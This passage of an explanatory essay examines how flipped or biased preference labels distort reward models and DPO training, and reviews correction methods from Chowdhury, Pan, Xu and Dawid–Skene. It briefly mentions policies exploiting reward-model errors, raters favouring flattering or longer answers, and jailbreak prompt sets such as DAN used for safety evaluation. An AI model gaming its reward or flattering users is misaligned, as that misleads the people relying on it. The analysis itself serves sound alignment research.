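When a fifth of the labels are flipped, even the worst answer wins 20% of its comparisons, so the learned difference in reward between two answers cannot exceed ln(0.8/0.2), or about 1.39. Small differences are multiplied by about 1 − 2ε, where ε is the fraction of labels flipped, just as the average of +1 and −1 signals is. Large differences shrink much more, so the reward model separates a bad answer from a disastrous one poorly.

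For example, suppose a starting model gives a good answer and a dangerous one equally often, and the true gap between their scores is 4. With correct scores and a KL coefficient β of 1, the optimal policy gives the dangerous answer 2% of the time. With the compressed gap of 1.32, it does so 21% of the time. A developer could get back to 2% by reducing β to 0.33, but no single value of β can undo the compression for every pair. At 0.33, small gaps would be magnified, so a true gap of 0.5 would have the effect of a gap of 0.9.

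The same formula describes a group of raters who make no mistakes but have different preferences. If 80% put A ahead by 2 points and 20% put B ahead by 2 points, A's share is again 73%. An analyst with only the pooled labels can't distinguish this from a 20% flip rate. With records of who gave each label, the analyst could check whether the votes for B come from the same people each time.

### When the ranking survives

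If A is truly better, its recorded share stays above half at any flip rate below 50%. A developer with unlimited labels on every pair could therefore recover the correct ranking.

But if raters never compare two answers directly, the reward model can rank them wrongly even with unlimited labels. Suppose A is 4 points better than C, B is 1 point better than D, and D is 2 points better than C. B is then 3 points better than C, so A is the best. Raters compare A with C, B with D and D with C, but never A with B. With ε = 0.2, the reward model learns that A is 1.32 points above C. It also learns that B is 0.57 points above D and D is 0.99 above C, which puts B 1.56 points above C. It ranks B above A because the wrong labels shrink the one large gap more than the two smaller ones combined.

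Real datasets are also limited, and many pairs have only one label. With a true gap of 2 and a flip rate of 20%, that label favours the worse answer 27% of the time. A reward model can correct for this if it learns from many similar pairs, since most of their labels will be right. But a large neural network can also memorise individual labels. The loss on a single label, −log σ(gap), keeps falling as the predicted gap grows, so continued training on a wrong label pushes the model to favour the worse answer by an ever larger margin.

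Ziegler and colleagues went through their labels only once in each round of training, to prevent the reward model from fitting a small dataset too closely. Pan and colleagues argue that standard training inevitably memorises errors. They divide the average loss for an example x into two parts:

(1 − ρ(x)) × loss on the true label + ρ(x) × loss on a wrong label,

where ρ(x) is the chance that this particular example has a wrong label. The formula is correct, but it doesn't make memorisation inevitable. If similar examples share the same ρ and it is below one half, the true label still has more influence.

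Label errors are a more serious problem where ρ(x) is above one half. Suppose one question in six is medical, and raters mislabel 60% of the medical comparisons and none of the others. The overall error rate is only 10%. But if one medical answer is truly 2 points better than another, the reward model will score it 0.31 points lower. A developer who knew only the overall rate would expect it to score 1.42 points higher. Collecting more labels of the same kind only makes the wrong estimate more precise.

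### Simulated teachers in robot control

Researchers can measure the harm directly by adding errors to labels and training on the altered labels. B-Pref, a benchmark that Lee and colleagues published in 2021, provided simulated teachers for this purpose. Each teacher is a program that uses the task reward to compare two clips of a robot. Researchers can make it flip some of its answers, skip questions or rate clips with similar rewards as equal. They can also make it give more weight to the end of a clip, as a forgetful person might, or choose more randomly when the rewards are close.

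Yang and colleagues used a simulated teacher of this kind for their four-legged robots, with 2,000 comparisons per task. Without flips, their method averaged 847 points over four tasks, compared with 631 for the next-best method. Performance fell gradually as they raised the flip rate to 20%, but their method still scored highest. On four tasks with a simulated walker, its performance hardly changed until the flip rate reached 20%.

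Another of their tests helps explain this. Cutting the number of comparisons from 2,000 to 200 lowered performance on the four-legged tasks by only about 10%. With 20% of labels flipped, a learner needs about 2.8 times as many for the same precision, so 2,000 labels are about as informative as 700 correct ones, still far more than the 200 that gave most of the performance. At a flip rate of 45%, it would need 100 times as many labels, which is consistent with the drop in performance as the rate approached 50%.

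### Flipped labels and language models

Pan and colleagues flipped labels in three datasets but left the test labels unchanged. They reduced each rating to good or bad and trained a small network to predict that label from a language model's internal representation of the answer. They then measured how much of the variation in the test labels the predictions explained. The table compares ordinary training with their method, which ignores labels that clash with those of similar answers.

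| Dataset | Ordinary training, 20% flipped | Their method, 20% flipped | Their method, 5% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer | 9% | 31% | 38% |
| UltraFeedback | 40% | 46% | 47% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 64% | 77% | 79% |

They don't report how well ordinary training performs without flipped labels, so the total harm is unknown. The gap between the first two columns suggests how much of that harm was avoidable, though their method also differs from ordinary training in other ways.

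The flips probably harmed HelpSteer most because its labels are so uneven. The paper's error figures imply that only about 10% of the test labels belong to the rarer class. If the training labels are similar, 100 of them include 10 rare and 90 common ones. Flipping 20% of each leaves 8 rare labels intact and turns 18 common labels into rare ones. The rare class then has 26 labels, of which 18, or 69%, are wrong. A flip rate that sounds moderate can therefore make most of the labels in a rare class wrong, and in a safety dataset that class may be the dangerous answers.

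Under ordinary training, using a larger language model reduced the error only slightly. On PKU-SafeRLHF, the average squared error fell from 0.087 to 0.078 when the researchers replaced the 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 with the 72-billion-parameter one. Their method reached 0.066 with the smaller model. The researchers kept the language model's parameters fixed in all these tests, so the results don't show how many wrong labels a large reward model would memorise if developers trained all of it.

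Pan and colleagues also used the reward models to train two chatbots, and tested these on prompts designed to get harmful answers. Another language model judged whether each answer was safe:

| Set of prompts | Qwen2.5 7B, ordinary reward model | Qwen2.5 7B, their reward model | Llama 2 7B, ordinary reward model | Llama 2 7B, their reward model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | 73% | 75% | 95% | 97% |
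| FFT | 22% | 27% | 78% | 82% |
| DAN | 66% | 68% | 78% | 80% |

The ordinary reward model's squared error on this dataset was 56% higher, but the chatbots trained with that model were only one to five percentage points less safe. Label errors therefore affected the final policy, but much less than they affected the reward model. The training lasted only 20 steps, and a longer run would give a chatbot more opportunity to exploit mistakes in the scores. Both chatbots are also several generations old.

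### When accuracy and answer quality diverge

A reward model's accuracy on test comparisons doesn't always predict how good the trained model's answers will be. Chittepu and colleagues studied labels that record which of two preferences is stronger, for example that A beats B by more than C beats D. They used these labels to train Llama 3.2 3B with a version of direct preference optimisation (DPO), which adjusts a language model from preferences without a separate reward model. The trained model's own probabilities can then serve as scores.

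The researchers built the training data in two ways, either comparing every preference with two weaker ones or pairing preferences at random. The model trained on the first dataset picked the better answer in 80% of test comparisons, against 71% for the model trained on the second. But when UltraRM compared each model's own answers with those of an ordinary DPO model, the first model won 58% of the time and the second 62%. The researchers suggest that the first model gave up accuracy on some strong preferences to get many weak ones right.

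They then flipped 10%, 30% or 50% of the labels at random. Both versions won less often as the flip rate rose. Yet the first version's test accuracy rose slightly, perhaps because the noise stopped it from concentrating so much on weak preferences. A developer who looked only at accuracy would have concluded that the errors helped.

In another test, the labels were more likely to flip when the two preferences were similar in strength. The chance of a correct label was

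σ((m₁ − m₂)/τ),

where m₁ and m₂ are the strengths of the stronger and weaker preference, and a higher temperature τ means more errors. At τ = 1, a difference of 2 gives a correct label 88% of the time, and at τ = 16 only 53%. As the researchers raised τ from 1 to 16, the first version's accuracy rose from 81% to 84% and its win rate stayed at 56%. The second version's win rate rose from 56% to 59%.

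Chittepu and colleagues conclude that their method is robust to realistic mistakes, since people are most likely to err on close calls. They say that labels are largely unaffected when the two responses differ greatly in strength. But if the strengths come from UltraFeedback's scores, which run from 1 to 10, they can differ by at most 9. At τ = 16, even a pair that far apart would be labelled correctly only 64% of the time, so nearly all the labels would have been close to random.

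The model probably tolerated the flips because a flip in this experiment changes only which of two preferences is labeled as stronger. If the preference for A over B is stronger than the preference for C over D, the flipped label marks the second as stronger, but A is still labeled better than B, and C better than D. The experiment is therefore weak evidence about ordinary preference labels, where a flip marks the worse answer as better.

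### How well do artificial flips stand in for human mistakes?

Random flips are probably more harmful than human mistakes in one respect, because they affect obvious cases as often as close ones. A tired person is more likely to confuse two similar answers than to prefer gibberish to a good explanation, and confusing two answers of nearly equal quality does little harm. Ziegler and colleagues trained their reward models largely on pairs of similar quality, because all the texts in a comparison usually came from the same model.

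In another respect, random flips are milder than people's real mistakes, which often favour long or flattering answers. Pan and colleagues tested unequal flip rates, 10% for one label and 20% for the other, and their method did about as well as with equal rates. But those rates depended only on whether the true label was good or bad, not on any feature of the answer that a model could learn to exploit.

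The experiments also use test labels that are clean, or at least not deliberately flipped. Developers who train on human labels usually have to test the reward model on more labels of the same kind. If 20% of the test labels are flipped at random, a reward model that is right 90% of the time appears to be right only 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 74% of the time. This makes every model look worse, but the better models still score higher.

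When training and test labels share a bias, the worse reward model can score higher. Suppose raters wrongly choose the longer answer in 20% of comparisons, both in training and in the test. A reward model that has learned their bias perfectly scores 100% on the test, while one that always identifies the better answer scores 80%. Ziegler and colleagues warned that their own work faced this danger, because labellers from the same company supplied the training labels and judged the finished models.

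## Can the errors be detected and corrected?

Correcting wrong labels takes some knowledge of how they went wrong. A developer who knows that a fifth of the labels were flipped at random can undo the effect on average without identifying which ones are wrong. More often, the developer has to estimate the errors from the labels themselves. This is harder when error rates vary between raters or questions, and it fails when all the raters share the same bias.

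### Correcting for a known flip rate

*Provably Robust DPO* (Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan, 2024) corrects for random label flips in DPO, which trains a language model directly on preference labels. DPO gives an answer y the score β·log(π(y)/ρ(y)), where π is the model in training and ρ is the starting model, so an answer scores higher the more training has raised its probability. The loss on a label is −log σ(gap), where the gap is the stated winner's score minus the stated loser's.

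Suppose A is the better answer and the model currently gives it a 74% chance of winning. A label for A then has a loss of 0.30 and a label for B has a loss of 1.35. If a fifth of the labels flip, the average loss is 0.8 × 0.30 + 0.2 × 1.35 = 0.51, when it should be 0.30. The corrected loss is

[(1 − ε)·L(stated order) − ε·L(reversed order)] / (1 − 2ε).

With ε = 0.2, a correct label now scores (0.8 × 0.30 − 0.2 × 1.35)/0.6 = −0.05, and a flipped one scores (0.8 × 1.35 − 0.2 × 0.30)/0.6 = 1.70. The average is 0.8 × (−0.05) + 0.2 × 1.70 = 0.30, the same as with perfect labels.

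The correction works by making every update stronger. Ordinary DPO pushes the model towards the labelled order with a strength equal to the probability the model gives to the opposite order. Here that is 0.26 for a correct label and 0.74 for a flipped one, so the net push towards A is 0.8 × 0.26 − 0.2 × 0.74 = 0.06. The corrected loss adds ε/(1 − 2ε), or 0.33, to the strength of each update, whether the label is right or wrong. Since most labels are right, the net push rises to 0.8 × 0.59 − 0.2 × 1.07 = 0.26, the same as with clean labels.

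The method increases random variation. The loss on a label is now either −0.05 or 1.70, instead of 0.30 or 1.35, which raises its standard deviation from 0.42 to 0.70. For a simplified class of models, Chowdhury and colleagues calculate that the method needs roughly 1/(1 − 2ε)² times as many labels as DPO needs with clean data, the same factor as for a trainer's approval signals.

Their proof also assumes that the model's scores stay within fixed limits, which a large network's scores may exceed. With ordinary DPO, a label pushes the scores of the two responses apart, and the push fades as the gap between them grows. With the correction, the push never falls below 0.33 in this example, so if a pair has only one label, training keeps pushing the gap wider without limit, even if the label is wrong.

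An older method, conservative DPO, adds the two losses instead of subtracting one:

(1 − ε)·L(stated order) + ε·L(reversed order).

Conservative DPO limits memorisation, because with ε = 0.2 a single label can't push the gap between two responses' scores beyond 1.39. But it also shrinks the gap more than ordinary DPO does. With a fifth of the labels flipped, a true gap of 2 becomes 0.99 under ordinary DPO and 0.56 under conservative DPO.

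Chowdhury and colleagues compared the methods on film reviews. GPT-2 wrote four reviews for each opening, and a sentiment classifier supplied the true scores. The researchers kept pairs whose scores clearly differed and flipped 40% of the labels. The table shows the average score the classifier gave to reviews from the trained models, where 1 is the best possible.

| Training | Clean labels | Flipped labels, no correction | Flipped labels, conservative loss | Flipped labels, corrected loss |
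|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.99 | 0.88 | 0.83 | 0.99 |
| Reward model and reinforcement learning | 0.99 | 0.78 | 0.87 | 0.94 |

These flips were exactly the kind the formula assumes. The team also trained Llama 2 7B on Anthropic's dialogue data with ε set to 0.1. The corrected loss improved the win rate by 51% over the starting model's, compared with 46% for ordinary DPO and 39% for the conservative loss.

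### What if the flip rate is wrong?

If a share q of the labels favours A and the developer assumes a flip rate of ε′, the corrected loss is lowest when the model gives A a winning probability of

(q − ε′)/(1 − 2ε′).

Suppose the true gap is 2 and the actual flip rate is 20%, so that A wins 73% of the recorded comparisons. With many labels, the model learns these gaps:

| Assumed flip rate | Learned gap |
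|---|---|
| 0% | 0.99 |
| 10% | 1.30 |
| 20% | 2.00 |
| 25% | 3.10 |
| 30% | grows without limit |

Overestimating the flip rate is more dangerous here than underestimating it. At 30%, the formula implies that A should win more than 100% of the time, which no finite reward gap can produce. A still ranks above B in every row, but reinforcement learning would exaggerate A's lead.

The same thing happens if the developer mistakes honest disagreement for flips. Careful raters with different preferences can also produce a 73% share for A. Correcting for a 20% flip rate would then remove the minority's view from the scores, even though no rater had made a mistake.

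Chowdhury and colleagues suggest choosing ε by cross-validation, which means trying several values and keeping the one that works best on labels held back from training. But those labels contain flips too. If the developer judges the models by their ordinary loss on the held-back labels, the model that reproduces the recorded 73% will do best, given enough data, and the developer would end up making no correction.

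### The same correction for numerical rewards

Wang, Liu and Li (2018) had already applied this idea to reinforcement learning in *Reinforcement Learning with Perturbed Rewards*. They describe the errors with a confusion matrix, a table that gives the probability of recording each reward given the true reward.

For example, a trainer's approvals might be recorded as disapprovals 30% of the time, and disapprovals as approvals 10% of the time. The learner then replaces every recorded +1 with 2 and every recorded −1 with −1.33. A true +1 now averages 0.7 × 2 − 0.3 × 1.33 = 1, and a true −1 averages 0.1 × 2 − 0.9 × 1.33 = −1. Only these two replacement values make both averages equal the true values. As the sum of the two error rates approaches 100%, the replacement values grow without limit and the method stops working.

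When the error rates are unknown, the learner estimates them by collecting many rewards for the same action in the same state, treating the most common one as the truth, and counting how often the others differ from it. On five Atari games with an error rate of 30%, correcting the rewards with these estimates raised the combined score by 81% compared with learning from the uncorrected rewards. Carnival accounted for about 70% of that gain, and the score on Seaquest fell by more than a third.

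The estimate requires the true reward to be the same every time, because otherwise the learner can't tell variation in the reward from errors in recording it. Preference labels often have this problem, because honest disagreement can look the same as random flips. *The Distributional Reward Critic Framework for Reinforcement Learning Under Perturbed Rewards* (2024) extends the confusion matrix to continuous rewards and covers errors that change which policy is best.

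### Finding the unreliable raters

Wang and colleagues adapted their estimate from methods for combining the work of many labellers. The classic one is by Dawid and Skene, who published it in 1979. It needs several raters to answer the same questions, but nobody has to know the right answers:

1. Guess the right answer to each question by majority vote.
2. Compare each rater's labels with these guesses to estimate how often that rater makes each kind of mistake.
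3. Recalculate the probability of each answer, giving more weight to the raters who seem more accurate.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the estimates settle.

When votes are weighted by each rater's accuracy, one good rater can outvote two poor ones. Suppose one rater, who is right 90% of the time, chooses A, and two others, who are each right 60% of the time, choose B. The first vote multiplies the odds of A by 0.9/0.1 = 9, and each of the others divides them by 0.6/0.4 = 1.5. If the odds start even, they end at 9/1.5² = 4 to 1 in favor of A.

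The accuracies come from how often the raters agree. If two raters err independently and have accuracies p₁ and p₂, then

2 × (agreement rate) − 1 = (2p₁ − 1)(2p₂ − 1).

The good rater agrees with each of the others 58% of the time, and those two agree with each other 52% of the time. The left-hand side is therefore 0.16 for each pair that includes the good rater and 0.04 for the remaining pair. Solving the three equations for the three unknowns gives (2p₁ − 1)² = 0.16 × 0.16/0.04 = 0.64, so p₁ is 90%.

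The accuracy could also be 10%, since −0.8 has the same square as 0.8. If all three raters reversed every answer, they would agree with each other just as often. The method avoids this solution only because it starts from the majority vote, which assumes that most raters are usually right.

Given that assumption, a single rater who reverses everything does no harm. If the method estimates their accuracy at 10%, it treats their vote for A as strong evidence for B. A few questions with known answers will also expose such a rater. Suppose honest raters get 80% of these questions right and raters who reverse their answers get 20% right. A score of two out of ten is then 4,096 times as likely from a rater who reverses as from an honest one. Even if only one rater in a hundred reverses their answers, the odds are about 41 to 1 that someone with this score is doing so.

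Some users of public chatbots give false feedback on purpose. In *Learning from Data in the Mixed Adversarial Non-Adversarial Case* (2022), Ju, Xu and colleagues found that when training on such data, judging a user's whole record generally worked better than judging each piece of feedback separately. A troll who reverses answers in only one language is harder to catch, because a single accuracy figure for all languages hides the reversals, and calculating a figure for each language requires enough overlapping labels in each.

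Dawid and Skene's method can go badly wrong when raters share an error. Suppose one rater reads carefully and is right 90% of the time, while two others always choose the longer answer, which is better 70% of the time. If the careful rater's mistakes have nothing to do with length, the method reaches these estimates:

| Rater | True accuracy | Estimated accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Careful reader | 90% | 66% |
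| First rater who picks the longer answer | 70% | 100% |
| Second rater who picks the longer answer | 70% | 100% |

The two raters with the shortcut always agree, so the method treats them as perfect and counts the careful reader's disagreements as mistakes. Removing inconsistent raters carries a similar risk. Ghafouri and colleagues reported that removing them changed a small panel's verdict on 18.6% of requests, but they did not report that the new verdicts were better.

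### Estimating which labels flipped

A rater who is reliable on short answers may make many mistakes on long ones. Xu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *When Human Preferences Flip*, therefore give each comparison its own flip rate, ε(x). If the model thinks the stated winner is better with probability p, the chance of seeing that label is

(1 − ε(x))·p + ε(x)·(1 − p),

and the loss is minus the logarithm of this chance. A small second model predicts ε(x) from the lengths of the two answers, how unlikely the language model finds their wording, and how far apart it scores them.

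This loss multiplies the strength of an ordinary DPO update by

(1 − 2ε(x))·p / [(1 − 2ε(x))·p + ε(x)].

If ε(x) is 0.2, the factor is 0.69 for a label to which the model assigns a 74% probability of being right, and 0.23 for one to which it assigns 10%. Implausible labels therefore lose most of their influence, whereas Chowdhury and colleagues' correction strengthens all labels equally. The factor is zero at ε(x) = 0.5 and can become negative above that, in which case training moves the model toward the opposite of the label.

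Xu and colleagues tested the method on two public datasets, UltraFeedback and HH_Golden, against ordinary DPO and four other methods. In the table, accuracy is how often the trained model scored the better answer higher, and win rate is how often a language model preferred the trained model's answers to the starting model's. The rival figure is the best result from any of those five methods, and the best method varies.

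| Model and dataset | Labels flipped | Accuracy | Best rival's accuracy | Win rate | Best rival's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B, UltraFeedback | None | 73.1% | 70.8% | 66.9% | 67.0% |
| Pythia 1B, UltraFeedback | 40% | 70.8% | 54.1% | 69.8% | 67.3% |
| Pythia 1B, HH_Golden | None | 99.6% | 99.2% | 88.7% | 88.4% |
| Pythia 1B, HH_Golden | 40% | 98.8% | 62.0% | 78.6% | 54.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, UltraFeedback | 40% | 78.9% | 66.6% | 68.5% | 56.1% |

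The large gains all come from flips that the researchers added. They used a program of the same type as their flip-rate model, with the same kinds of features, and reversed every pair that it gave a flip probability of at least 0.8. To make the test harder, they gave their method only the lengths. Even so, the errors followed a fairly simple rule, and they had built the method to find such rules. On UltraFeedback, Pythia was more accurate with 40% of labels flipped than with 10%, where its accuracy was 67.2%, perhaps because the rule was easier to learn from more examples.

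In the same tests, the correction for a uniform flip rate sometimes did worse than no correction. With 40% of the UltraFeedback labels flipped, Pythia had 47.7% accuracy and a 57.8% win rate with Chowdhury and colleagues' method, compared with 51.9% and 64.4% with ordinary DPO. A rival team ran these tests, but the results suggest that a correction can make performance worse when the errors don't fit its assumptions.

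The theory behind the new method also doesn't cover what happens in practice, where the language model and the flip-rate model both start out inaccurate and have to improve together. Xu and colleagues prove only that the language model will learn the right preferences if the flip rates are accurate, and that the flip rates will become accurate if the preferences are already right. When they skipped an initial period of training for the flip-rate model, accuracy on HH_Golden with 20% of labels flipped fell from 97–99% to 77–85%.

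### Leaving out labels that don't fit

Pan and colleagues leave suspicious labels out instead of estimating a flip rate for each. Their method uses optimal transport, the mathematics of finding the cheapest way to match two collections, such as heaps of sand and the holes they have to fill. One collection here is the answers with their recorded labels. The other is the same answers with the reward model's current predictions. The cost of matching label i to prediction j is

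‖zᵢ − zⱼ‖² + ℓ(rᵢ, r̂ⱼ),

where z is a language model's internal representation of an answer, r is the label, r̂ is the prediction and ℓ is the loss. A match is cheap if the answers are similar and the prediction agrees with the label.

The program has to match only a share κ of the labels to the reward model's predictions, so it leaves out the labels that match worst. Suppose someone has labelled a rude answer "good", but the reward model predicts "bad" for similar answers and "good" only for very different ones. Every possible match for this label is poor, so the program drops it. The reward model then trains on the remaining matches, and the process repeats with its new predictions.

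In the tests with 20% of the labels flipped, this method also explained more of the variation in the test labels than any of 15 other methods for handling wrong labels. Its lead over the next-best method was small, at 31% to 28% on HelpSteer, 46.1% to 45.6% on UltraFeedback and 77% to 75% on PKU-SafeRLHF. Much of the benefit came from dropping labels. On PKU-SafeRLHF, a version that had to match every label explained 71%, about halfway between ordinary training and the full method.

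The developer has to choose how many labels to keep. Pan and colleagues estimate the error rate with Cleanlab and discard that share of the labels. On HH-RLHF, this would mean discarding 39% of the labels, although many of Cleanlab's flags may be false alarms. The researchers tested their method by flipping labels in three datasets that looked nearly clean. They did not test it on HH-RLHF or SHP, the two datasets that looked worst.

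Neither method, therefore, has been strongly tested on mistakes that people made. Xu and colleagues trained on UltraFeedback without flipping any labels themselves, but its labels come from a language model, and the researchers had removed close calls from the test set. Their method improved accuracy on this dataset but not the win rate.

Both methods would also struggle with a bias that most raters share. Xu and colleagues' features don't depend on which answer the rater chose, so their flip-rate model can learn that raters make more mistakes when the lengths differ, but not that the mistakes favour the longer answer. Pan and colleagues acknowledge that their method relies on correct labels being more consistent than wrong ones. If most raters mark long answers as good, those labels are highly consistent, and the method is more likely to drop the labels of the few who disagree.

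### Collecting better evidence

Some of these problems are easier to solve while people are still labelling. A developer can measure slips by asking the same person the same question twice, far enough apart that they forget their first answer. If their preference is stable and each answer flips independently with probability ε, the two answers will differ with probability 2ε(1 − ε). Contradictions in 18% of cases suggest a flip rate of 10%. This estimate will be too high if raters' preferences waver, and too low if raters repeat the same mistakes.

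Changing the question slightly can reveal some repeated mistakes. If the form sometimes asks which answer is worse, an attentive rater will pick the other answer, while someone who always clicks on the left will pick the same answer as both better and worse. Swapping the positions of the two answers exposes the same habit. Rewording a request without changing its meaning shows whether a rater is responding to the content or to a phrase such as "ignoring alarms". These checks should look like ordinary work. OpenAI's test questions in 2019 did not, because they came only from the starting model.

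Raters who have no opinion also need a way to say so. If they guess instead, the fitted gap shrinks, as in the earlier example where guessing on 30% of comparisons cut it from 2.2 points to 1.3. Letting those raters abstain would restore the full gap. The form should offer "about equal" separately from "don't know", since only the first is evidence that the gap is small. Raters paid by the comparison may use either option to skip difficult ones, so the developer should check which comparisons they skip.

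To detect a bias that raters hold consistently, the developer needs evidence that doesn't come from the same kind of judgement, such as the result of running the code, an expert's check of the facts, or a user's report a week later on whether the repair worked. OpenAI had some evidence of this kind when its expert testers expressed doubts about the GPT-4o update, but it gave more weight to the favourable ratings.

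A modest sample can be enough to estimate the error rate. If experts recheck 200 labels and find 20% of them wrong, the true rate is probably within about six percentage points of that. The sample is most useful if the developer divides it by the suspected cause of error. Suppose the raters were wrong in 35 of the 100 cases where the longer answer was worse, but in only 5 of the 100 where it was better. Correcting both groups for the overall 20% error rate would change the better answer's share of the votes from 65% to 75% in the first group, and from 95% to an impossible 125% in the second. The model would learn a reward gap of 1.1 points when the better answer is shorter and an unlimited gap when it is longer, so the correction would make the length bias worse. Correcting each group with its own error rate avoids this.

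### A shared bias or a shared preference?

Without outside evidence, the labels can't separate what raters value from what misleads them. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the labels determine an answer's total score:

total score = quality + bias.

In the earlier business plan example, the flattering answer had a quality of 0.7 and got a bonus of 0.5 because the raters enjoyed flattery. The labels would be the same if its quality were 1.2 and it got no bonus. Collecting more labels would make the estimate of the 1.2 total more precise but would not show how much of it came from quality and how much from the bonus.

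Armstrong and Mindermann make a more general argument in *Occam's Razor is Insufficient to Infer the Preferences of Irrational Agents* (2018). They treat behaviour as the product of what a person wants and how the person turns wants into choices. An observer sees only the choices. For a labeller who always picks the flattering answer, at least three explanations fit perfectly:

| What the labeller wants | How the labeller chooses |
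|---|---|
| Flattery | Picks the answer they like most |
| Candour | Picks the answer they like least |
| Neither | Picks flattery out of habit |

Preferring the simplest account does little to rule out the second explanation, absurd as it sounds, because it is hardly more complicated than the first. It only reverses both the want and the way of choosing. The third may be simpler than either. A realistic account, in which the labeller wants candid advice but has a weakness for praise, is likely to be longer than any of the three because it has to describe both the want and the weakness. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that simplicity is not enough, and that the observer must add assumptions about what people want or how they go wrong.

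Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues reached a similar result for machines in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017). As Wang and colleagues summarise it, any learner can be misled if it can assume nothing about how the reward was corrupted. For example, a robot's sensor might report 10 points in each of two rooms when one reading is false. With only those readings, the robot has no basis for choosing between the rooms.

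Wang and colleagues reply that their method doesn't contradict this result, because it assumes that the errors are random and follow a fixed confusion matrix. Much weaker assumptions can also help. Assuming that most raters are right more often than not rules out the possibility that everyone has reversed their answers. If the robot can check a room's reward from several places, and at most two of them give false readings, readings from five places are enough for the majority to be right.

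Such assumptions are reasonable for many factual questions, where a developer can also test them against outside evidence. For matters of taste, a developer can show raters what may have influenced them and ask whether they want to change their answer. Someone who chose the flattering reply might switch after reading that the business plan would lose money, which suggests that they had wanted good advice. This still assumes that people's informed choices reflect their wishes better than their first reactions do. Most people would probably accept that for a business plan, but it is less obvious for a joke, where the first reaction may be what matters.
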